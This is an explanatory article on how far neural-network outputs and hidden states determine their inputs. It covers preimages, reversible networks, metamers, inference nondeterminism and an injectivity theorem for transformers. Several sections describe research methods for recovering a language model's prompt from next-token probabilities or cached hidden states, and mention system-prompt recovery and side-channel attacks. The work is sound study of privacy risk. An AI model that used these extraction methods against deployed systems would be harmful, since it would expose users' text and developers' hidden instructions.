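# Non-invertible models and non-unique explanations: how far a machine-learning decision can be traced back to its inputs

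## What does it mean for a model to be invertible, or for an explanation to be unique?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function fits a set of examples, and the model then turns each new input (a photograph, a loan application, a passage of text) into an output (a label, a score, the next word). People affected by an output, and the engineers responsible for it, often want to trace it back to whatever produced it. Recovering the input from the output is called inversion. For many functions it cannot be done in full, because several different inputs lead to the same output. Similarly, different settings of the adjustable numbers can give the same function, and different accounts of how a model works can agree with everything anyone has observed about it.

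### Networks and their hidden states

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* (2016) describes the basic kind as a chain of functions, f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))), where each function is a layer. A layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number in the resulting list is called a unit. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

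The last layer gives the output. The layers before it are called hidden layers because the training examples specify the correct output but not what these layers should compute. The list of numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input is its hidden state. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers will represent, which is a large part of why explaining a network takes work.

The same chapter contains a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is exclusive or (XOR): given two binary numbers x1 and x2, return 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A purely linear model cannot do this, and the best linear fit outputs 0.5 for all four inputs. Two hidden units are enough:

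h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| Input (x1, x2) | Sums before ReLU | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The last column is XOR. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden state because both hidden units depend only on the sum x1 + x2. The difference between these inputs is lost before the ReLU, and no later layer can recover it. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have different hidden states but the same output.

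The task does not require this pattern. A network with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output h1 + h2 gives the same four outputs as before, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have different hidden states, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same one. Correct outputs alone therefore do not determine which inputs a network merges before the output, or at which layer.

### Inverting a function

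A function is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different inputs to the same value. Two different inputs with the same value form a collision. The preimage of a value is the set of all inputs that the function sends to it. Among the four binary inputs to the XOR network, the preimage of the hidden state (1, 0) has two members, and the preimage of (2, 1) contains only (1, 1). An observer who sees (2, 1) in the hidden layer therefore knows the input, even though the function is not injective. If the network accepts any real numbers, the preimages become much larger. The output is 1 at every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1, and it is 0 on the line x1 + x2 = 2 and throughout the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

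An inverse is a function that takes each value back to the input it came from. According to *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020), an inverse on a network's range (the values it can produce) is well defined only when the network is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same value. Strict definitions of invertibility also require the network to reach every value in some larger space, but this hardly matters for tracing a decision, because the network has already produced the value being traced.

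Invertibility also has weaker senses. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) separates the strict sense from invertibility on a finite collection of inputs, which requires only as many distinct outputs as distinct inputs. The XOR network is not invertible even in this sense, because its four inputs produce only three hidden states and two outputs. Badger's working definition counts a model as invertible if someone can find and run the inverse with a feasible amount of compute, which he sets at around 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. This practical sense is much stricter than the finite one, because a hidden state may determine the input uniquely even when nobody has a workable way to recover that input.

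Working back from effects to causes is an inverse problem, like reconstructing the inside of a body from X-ray measurements. In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions for such a problem to be well posed. A solution must exist, be unique, and be stable, meaning that it changes continuously with the data, so a small measurement error cannot make it jump. Injectivity guarantees uniqueness. Without it, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) notes, inferring the input from the output is ill-posed.

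The XOR network can break each condition separately. Its output never exceeds 1, so a recorded output of 1.2 has no preimage and must be a mistake. Uniqueness fails at the collisions in the table. Stability can fail even where the function is injective. For example, suppose x2 is fixed at 0 and x1 is either between 0 and 1 or else above 2 and at most 3. The output is x1 on the lower range and 2 − x1 on the upper range, and no two of these inputs collide. But an output of 0 comes from x1 = 0, while an output of −0.001 comes from x1 = 2.001, so an error of 0.001 in reading the output changes the recovered input by more than 2.

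### Inputs, parameters and explanations

All of this concerns one map, from inputs to outputs (or to hidden states), with the parameters held fixed. Call it the input map.

The parameter map takes a setting of the network's parameters to the function the network computes. Berner and colleagues (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, call the parameter setting the parametrization and the function the realization. The map is many-to-one because different settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with the weights attached to them, leaves every output unchanged.

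The explanation map takes a candidate explanation to the evidence we would expect if it were right. If the evidence is the table of four outputs, both "either input is 1, but not both" and "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1" fit it, although they are different procedures with different intermediate steps. Adding the hidden states to the evidence rules out the second procedure for the XOR network, but not the first. The second procedure needs an intermediate quantity, "x1 without x2", that differs between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the network has the same hidden state for both inputs, so this quantity can't be computed from that state. (In the alternative network with the subtractions, the second procedure fits instead, with one hidden unit for each half of the formula.) More evidence shrinks the set of explanations that fit, but not necessarily to one.

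Each of these maps can be many-to-one while the others are not, even for very small functions. For f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, feeding in (1, 0) and then (0, 1) reveals the weights, but if both weights are 1, those two inputs give the same output. For f(x) = a·b·x, the settings a = 1, b = 2 and a = 2, b = 1 both double the input, so we can recover the input by halving the output but can't recover a and b. If the only candidate explanations are "and", "or" and "exclusive or", the four outputs of the XOR network single out the last, even though different inputs give the same output and the network's units can be swapped without changing what it computes. For f(x) = w·x with w = 2, we can recover both the input and the weight, but we can't tell from the outputs whether the procedure multiplies by two or adds the number to itself. Proving that a model is injective on its inputs is therefore no evidence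 that its behaviour has a unique explanation.

Statisticians call uniqueness in the parameter map identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of the observable data, so that unlimited data would settle its value. If a parameter is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot settle its value. In practice the definition allows for harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling the units of a network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, study whether the function determines the parameters up to these changes. They also distinguish identifiability from a stronger property, inverse stability, which requires nearly equal functions to come from nearly equal parameters. This is Hadamard's third condition applied to parameters. Inverse stability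 does not hold in general for ordinary fully connected networks when the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their outputs. Berner and colleagues point out that nearby parameters do give nearby functions on any bounded region.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but posit different internal computations, so a one-line summary of a network and a unit-by-unit account of it need not conflict. The fixed standard matters because it makes little sense to call an explanation unique without saying which tests it passed and which alternatives were considered.

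### Replaying a run and explaining it

None of this uncertainty affects the forward direction. Anyone who has the input and the parameters can repeat the arithmetic that produces the output. A large language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picks each token by a random draw from a list of probabilities. The record must then also include the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its draws. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so no seed is needed.

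Experience with commercial models seems to contradict this. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a measurement in which 1,000 requests with one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 0.1 if it subtracts first. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so completions can differ without any randomness inside the network. With routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

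The answers vary, then, because of a condition that nobody wrote down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what to record: the type of hardware, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among processors, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs on unmodified software matched bit for bit, except in a few routines for compressed weights that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Operators can also remove the dependence on batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), the serving systems vLLM and SGLang and the developer DeepSeek have brought modes that do this into production, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they add minimal overhead. Mahale warns that a replay is valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software. That is sound advice for record keeping,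 but the limit is not fundamental, since Cankaya imitated the rounding of several graphics processors in software and, in one test on a component of a language model, matched all 71 million intermediate numbers.

A complete causal record of a decision can therefore be obtained. If the record omits the input, one must again search a preimage for it. If the record includes the input, it still does not give a reason for the decision. For the input (1, 0) to the XOR network, the record fits on a line: 1 + 0 = 1, which ReLU keeps; 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which ReLU keeps; 1 − 2·0 = 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the straightforward explanation. They observe that it is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but is typically not a good explanation because it is neither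 concise nor illuminating. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the trace lists them all. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, likewise hold that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless by itself as an explanation of its behaviour in a specific context. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, yet nobody they know feels they grasp how its processing works.

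A neural network can be hard to explain even when it is small. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network with two hidden units and eleven parameters learns the rule "if x then y, else z" to within 1% error. A person can build a readable solution by hand, with one unit for "x and y" and the other for "not x, and z". Training produced a different solution, with weights such as 2.47 and −2.74, and different runs can give quite different weights. Poole and Mackworth find it difficult to explain why the learned solution works.

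Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a good explanation as one that compresses the phenomenon in a way that helps someone understand it. Compression leaves things out, and there is usually more than one way to do it. For the input (1, 0), the output 1 can be explained by the fact that x1 is 1 (setting it to 0 changes the output to 0), that x2 is 0 (setting it to 1 also changes the output to 0), or that the two inputs differ. All three explanations are correct, and the arithmetic gives no basis for ranking them.

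They nevertheless argue that there is a single right explanation, which they call the ur-explanation. It is the idealised account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures the model has learned. Their argument adapts one from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from the truth. Similarly, an account that correctly predicts a network's activations layer after layer probably matches what the network computes. This seems a fair reason to prefer explanations that predict well, but it is a much weaker argument for uniqueness, because it would equally support two incompatible explanations that predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues found such pairs in networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations.

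## Can an input be worked out from a model's output?

An input usually can't be fully worked out from a model's output, because several of the operations that networks use map different inputs to the same result. How much of the input can be recovered depends on which output is available, since a single label carries far less information than the list of probabilities used to choose it.

### Operations that discard information

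| Operation | What it does | Two inputs with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replaces negative numbers with zero | −3 and −0.5 both give 0 |
| Max-pooling | Keeps only the largest number in a group | (7, 2, 1, 4) and (7, 6, 0, 0) both give 7 |
| Matrix with a null space | Computes weighted sums in which some changes cancel out | For x1 + x2, (1, 0) and (5, −4) both give 1 |
| Normalisation | Subtracts the mean and divides by the spread | (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both give (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |
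| Softmax | Turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1 | (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Choice of a label | Keeps only the name of the most probable class | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) both give the first class |

The null space of a matrix is the set of changes to the input that leave the output unchanged. Any matrix that produces fewer numbers than it receives has a null space that includes nonzero changes.

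These losses differ greatly in size. Softmax loses only one number, a constant added to every score. A ReLU unit loses much more because it sends half of its input space to zero, as *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out. Many modern networks add a layer's input back to its output, but this doesn't guarantee that the input can be recovered. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives the example x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x, so 3 and −3 both become 3.

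A lossy operation does not always make the whole network lossy. ReLU loses no information if all its inputs are positive, and a difference between two inputs that is lost on one path through the network may be preserved on another. Language models contain several of the operations in the table, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. A lossy operation is therefore a reason to check whether any of the inputs of interest produce the same output, but it does not prove that any do.

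### The set of inputs behind one output

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the inputs that produce a given output are those that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. These inputs form a polyhedron, a flat-sided region that may extend forever (a bounded one is called a polytope). The output's full preimage is a union of polyhedra, with at most one for each on/off pattern. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe an algorithm that finds these polyhedra by working backwards one layer at a time.

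Suppose we know only that the XOR network returned at least 0.5, and that its inputs could be any real numbers. Its two hidden units have four on/off patterns:

- With both units off, the output is 0, which is too low.
- With only the first on, the output is x1 + x2, which gives the strip where x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.
- With both on, the output is 2 − (x1 + x2), which gives the strip from 1 to 1.5.
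- The second unit is never on without the first.

The preimage is the two strips together. If the inputs must lie in some bounded box, the strips become polytopes.

In a ReLU layer with as many units as inputs and an invertible weight matrix, a hidden state without zeros comes from exactly one input. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) shows that, in such a layer, the set of inputs that produce a given hidden state (its preimage) has a higher dimension when the state has more zeros.

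A preimage can be informative even when it contains infinitely many inputs. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate the parabola x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20, and asked which inputs produce an output between 100 and 105. For the parabola itself, the answer is −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. The network's preimage was −80.88 to −77.35 and 68.46 to 71.48, so the network was badly wrong outside its training range and had lost the parabola's symmetry. They also proved that the network never outputs a negative number, by showing that the preimage of the negative numbers is empty.

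Exact computation is difficult because the number of pieces can double with every hidden unit. For three layers of 100 units, the bound is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of the candidate regions were empty in Forets and Schilling's experiments, but exact computation is still infeasible for large networks. *PREMAP* (2024) instead computes provable approximations made of non-overlapping polytopes.

Counting a classifier's possible inputs and outputs shows how large its preimages must be. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and networks trained on it commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. With 256 possible levels per value, there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images, so at least one label must cover at least 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁴ of them. An image takes about 1.2 million bits to store, and a label takes about ten. Even the full list of 1,000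 probabilities, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes only 32,000 bits, so some images must share the same list.

Nearly all of those images look like random noise, which weakens the argument somewhat. Someone who knows that the input was a real photograph from a particular archive has far fewer candidates, and could easily be able to distinguish them using the 1,000 probabilities. A label alone isn't enough to distinguish all the photographs in an archive of more than 1,000.

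### Reversible networks

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier that discards nothing until its final step. They were testing a belief many researchers had held for some years, that a network has to discard irrelevant detail to classify well. Leaving aside some reshuffling, each block splits its numbers into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F can be any function. Since b is part of the output, one can compute F(b) and subtract it from the other half to recover a. With a = 3, b = 2 and F(b) = b², the block outputs 2 and 7, and the inverse recovers a as 7 − 4 = 3. F need not be invertible, because the inverse computes F(b) and never has to undo F.

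A version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet validation images, against 24.7% for a standard network of similar size. A version with 181 million parameters matched the standard network. The smaller model's inverse reconstructed validation images from the last reversible layer with an average relative error of about three parts in a million. A network therefore does not need to discard detail internally to achieve good accuracy on this task.

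The image still cannot be worked out from the label. After the reversible layers, the i-RevNet averages over positions in the image, applies a ReLU and reduces the result to 1,000 scores. The counting argument applies to this final stage as it does to any other classifier.

Normalizing flows are generative models that turn random noise into data such as images through a chain of invertible layers. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that this construction guarantees an exact inverse under its assumptions. A flow can preserve all the information in its input because its output is the same size, but a classifier built on a flow must still reduce that output to a label.

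An exact inverse can also fail on a real computer. A layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789 can be undone by subtracting 0.123456789 and multiplying by 10. After ten such layers, however, two inputs that differ by 1 have outputs that differ by only 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it will usually round both outputs to the same number.

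*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of layer to show how the problem arises. The reconstruction error is at most L·δ + δ′, where δ and δ′ are the rounding errors in the forward and inverse computations, and L is the largest factor by which the inverse stretches distances. In the paper's example L is 10¹⁰, so Hadamard's stability condition nearly fails.

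They then tested Glow, a well-known flow, after training it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Glow reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but its reconstruction error was infinite for every image of three kinds of random noise, and for between 25% and 39% of the images in three collections of unfamiliar photographs. A flow with a built-in limit on stretching never had infinite error. The problem can't be detected from a model's accuracy. One reversible classifier got 89.07% of test images right and had infinite reconstruction error, while the same design with a penalty on stretching got 89.47% right and reconstructed its inputs well.

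*Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes a flow that is exactly invertible in theory but can lose this property in practice. The inverse could be restored by adding noise during training, gradually reducing it to zero, and running the finished model in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Collisions that people can see

Counting shows that collisions exist, and some of them are between images that look clearly different, not just between photographs that differ by a speck of dust. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a fully reversible ImageNet classifier whose output contains as many numbers as the image. It uses 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and ignores the rest when classifying. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting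 image looked like the second but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to common networks of the time, so the effect did not come from an unusually poor model. An ordinary, non-reversible network had the same weakness. The researchers could adjust an image step by step until its scores were very close to those of an unrelated image. They call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays fixed while the content that should determine the label changes. They argue that it arises because standard training rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence available.

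Networks often change their answer after tiny alterations that a person would not notice, and developers train them on altered examples to prevent this. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to the opposite fault, in which a change to the input alters its true class but not the model's output.

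Related work on hidden states borrows the term "metamers" from the study of vision. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) explains that lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to humans because the eye has only three types of colour sensor.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded a network's hidden state for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same hidden state. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the match was far better than chance and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

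In two experiments covering ten vision networks, with 22 and 21 participants, human recognition fell as the matched layer got deeper and was close to chance at the last layers. Many of the matched images looked like noise to people, while the networks recognised them as well as the originals. Two speech networks gave a similar result when 20 listeners had to pick the spoken word from 793 options. Training on adversarially altered examples made metamers easier to recognise, though those from late layers remained much harder than natural images. This is in slight tension with Jacobsen's result, but the two tests measure different things, and a network could improve on one and get worse on the other.

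The hidden states matched closely but not exactly, so the experiment is better evidence of instability than of true collisions. An observer with a slightly imprecise reading of the hidden state could not tell the photograph from the noise. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, the metamers of a standard network became more recognisable. A picture reconstructed from a hidden state may therefore be clear partly because of the search method, so its clarity is weak evidence that the state determines the picture.

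Recent studies suggest that many of these near-collisions are specific to one network or family of networks. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. Metamers made to match several convolutional networks (a standard design for images) at once were recognisable to people and to other networks. Matching several standard transformers, the design behind most language models, did not produce this improvement.

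In a larger study, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 networks in 15 families, each fitted to predict activity in people's visual cortex. They made 9,000 metamers that preserved one family's predictions and measured how much every family's predictions changed. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the average change was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families. A second, different model can therefore often distinguish inputs that produce the same output in the first, but this helps only someone who has the second model's output for the same input.

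### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

Badger describes a language model's next-token prediction as a many-to-one function from a whole sequence to a single token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens and only 32,000 possible next tokens. Before it picks a token, however, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and this list contains much more information than the chosen token does.

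Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second language model to reconstruct the prompt from the list of next-token probabilities. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities from many successive tokens of the answer. They compressed these probabilities first because the full set would be very large.

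The compression relies on how little softmax discards. The model's final hidden state h is a list of D numbers. The score of token i is a weighted sum of them, wᵢ·h, and its log-probability is that score minus a constant c shared by all tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token r removes the constant:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

In general, D such differences determine h up to a fixed linear transformation. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes about 4,600 probabilities per step, compared with 100,277 for the earlier method. An outsider could obtain them through interfaces that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. As of 2025, some providers had withdrawn that option.

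Nazir and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The method recovered 51% of new prompts word for word when they were of the same kind as its training data, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The figures were 60% and 17% for programming requests, which it had not trained on, and 13% and 7% for a set of conversational prompts. Recovery improved with longer answers, probably because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase parts of its prompt as it goes on.

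Recovery was much less successful for system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text. An inverter trained on one model also transferred poorly to others, and on Mistral 7B Instruct it did worse than a method that uses only the text of the answers. The inverter seems to depend heavily on what it has learned about typical prompts and how one particular model responds to them. Its output is best treated as a guess, which anyone with access to the model can test by running the guessed prompt and comparing the probabilities.

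### When the input is on record

A bank that has kept only the word "refused" cannot work out what the application said, because the decision gives almost no information about it. Outside information may help. For example, a bank that received only one application that morning knows which one it refused.

If the bank has kept the application and the model, an analyst doesn't need to reconstruct the input. The analyst can run the model again, change one figure and see whether the answer changes. Collisions then help the analyst identify changes that would have made no difference. In the XOR network, raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. In the reversible image classifier, an analyst can replace nearly everything a person would recognise in a photograph without changing any of the 1,000 probabilities. That is a serious fault in the classifier, and finding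 it requires access to the images and the network as well as the labels.

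## Does a language model's internal state preserve its whole prompt?

The internal state of an idealised language model that calculates with exact real numbers almost certainly preserves the whole prompt. Real models round their numbers, and the state from which they predict the next token has a fixed size, so it can't preserve every long prompt. But searches through billions of pairs of ordinary prompts have found no pair with the same state at normal precision.

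A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for each position in the prompt. At each layer, an operation called attention updates each position's state with a weighted average of information from other positions. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that position's state after the final layer, called the last-token state. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

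### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives different prompts different last-token states. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but randomly drawn starting parameters have zero probability of producing one. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head per layer, and a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh instead of ReLU. The starting parameters must come from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, so that no single value has a positive probability. The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

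The proof fixes two prompts and varies the model's parameters θ. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the prompts' last-token states. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0, so the question is how much of the parameter space satisfies that equation.

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and their combinations are all real-analytic. A transformer with a smooth nonlinear function consists entirely of such operations, so h is real-analytic. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. Otherwise its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

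The first hidden unit of the XOR network shows why smoothness matters. With adjustable weights, it computes ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2), so the input (1, 0) gives ReLU(w1) and (0, 1) gives ReLU(w2). These are equal if w1 = w2 or if neither weight is positive. The second case covers a quarter of the plane of possible weights, so a random draw could easily land there. The function tanh is real-analytic and never takes the same value twice, so with tanh the two inputs collide only on the line w1 = w2, where a random draw has zero probability of landing. The original XOR network's weights are on that line because its designers set both to 1.

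To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything after the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and position at the input) and choose embeddings that differ at the end. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position gives nearly all its weight to the first mismatch and copies information about the token there. Such a network would be useless as a language model, but its existence is enough for the proof. Since there are finitely many prompts, there are finitely many pairs, and combining finitely many sets without volume gives a set without volume.

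Training could in principle undo this, because gradient descent might move many different starting parameters to values at which two prompts produce the same internal state. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and error θ²/2. A gradient step of size η takes θ to θ − ηθ, so η = 1 sends every starting value to 0, while η = 0.5 halves each value and leaves the distribution spread out.

For a transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues examine the determinant of the training step's derivative matrix, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near a point. The determinant is also real-analytic, so they again need only one point where it isn't zero. They use the point where every parameter is zero. The determinant there is (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where η is the step size, d is the number of entries in the state and w is the difference between a uniform guess and the correct next-token probabilities.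 Since w is always shorter than 1, the determinant is positive for any step size below 1. A training step therefore can't map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. The parameters still have a density after each step (absolute continuity), so collisions still have probability zero.

The guarantee holds only for a finite number of steps, since halving θ forever would bring it to 0. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, but notes that the argument doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Developers of large models routinely use both, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their training. One can also build a collision by hand by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's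 internal state.

The theorem holds even when a model uses lossy operations such as normalisation. A model receives only finitely many different prompts, and an operation would make two of them indistinguishable only if they produced exactly the values that it maps to the same output.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the theorem from the last-token state to the full list of next-token probabilities, so in the idealised model that list also identifies the prompt. The step from state to probabilities is also real-analytic, so for any two different prompts they need only one parameter setting that gives different probabilities. They get one by making a different token the most likely for each prompt.

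Hu and colleagues apply this to text that a model wrote under a hidden instruction. With unlimited text, no other instruction would fit as well as the true one. In their main experiment, a model told to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and they searched for the instruction that best predicted those numbers. Of 20 recovered instructions, 18 named the right animal. But the wording differed from the original, and the true instruction fitted better, with an average prediction error of 0.410 against 0.437 for the recovered ones. Uniqueness was therefore of limited practical help, because the search got close to the best-fitting instruction but didn't find it.

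### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a procedure, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt was "a b". The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so we run the model on "a", "b" and "c" in turn and find that "a" reproduces the recorded state. The state at the second position depends on the first two tokens, and we now know the first, so we run "a a", "a b" and "a c" and find that "a b" matches.

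This takes at most six trials, three for each position. With only the last state, we couldn't check the first token separately and might have to try all nine two-token prompts. The gap grows quickly with prompt length. For a 20-token prompt and the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, SIPIT needs at most about a million trials, while trying every possible prompt could take about 10⁹⁴.

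In a test on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly. Each was 20 tokens long, and about a tenth were random strings of tokens. Recovery took 28 seconds on average when SIPIT used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried them in random order. SIPIT can still recover a prompt when the recorded states contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

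Servers often cache intermediate numbers for every position to avoid recomputing them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text and should have the same data-protection duties. This seems right if the company stores the states at every position, but it follows less easily if the company stores only the last state, because SIPIT recovers each token from the state at that token's own position.

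Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies a different method to GPT-2 but still uses the states at every position. Other researchers have trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the last state only, but recovered only part of it. With Llama 1B, Badger recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token passages, 11% at 64 tokens and 5% at 512. The last figure is hardly better than the 4.7% he obtained from a smaller, untrained transformer.

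When Badger trained a transformer specifically to reproduce its input, one state was enough to recover 95% of the tokens in 256-token passages, so the size of the state is not the main obstacle at these lengths. He concludes that ordinary language models retain little information about their input. But his test measures practical invertibility, and a state could still identify the prompt through differences too small for the decoder to detect.

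In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) had somewhat more success, recovering about half the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The share of exact tokens they recovered fell as passages got longer, but the meaning survived relatively well. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) also aims to recover a prompt's meaning, rather than its exact words, from one state. For now, someone who obtains only the last state of a long prompt can expect to learn roughly what the prompt was about.

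### How far apart the states are

Nikolaou and colleagues searched directly for collisions by comparing the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all. The prompts came from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. They found no collisions in any of the models they tested. The closest two states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.

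These numbers are large but cover only a tiny share of the possible pairs. Single-token prompts alone form 34 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and the number grows exponentially with prompt length. The distances between states are more useful than the absence of collisions, because they indicate how much error it would take to make two states indistinguishable.

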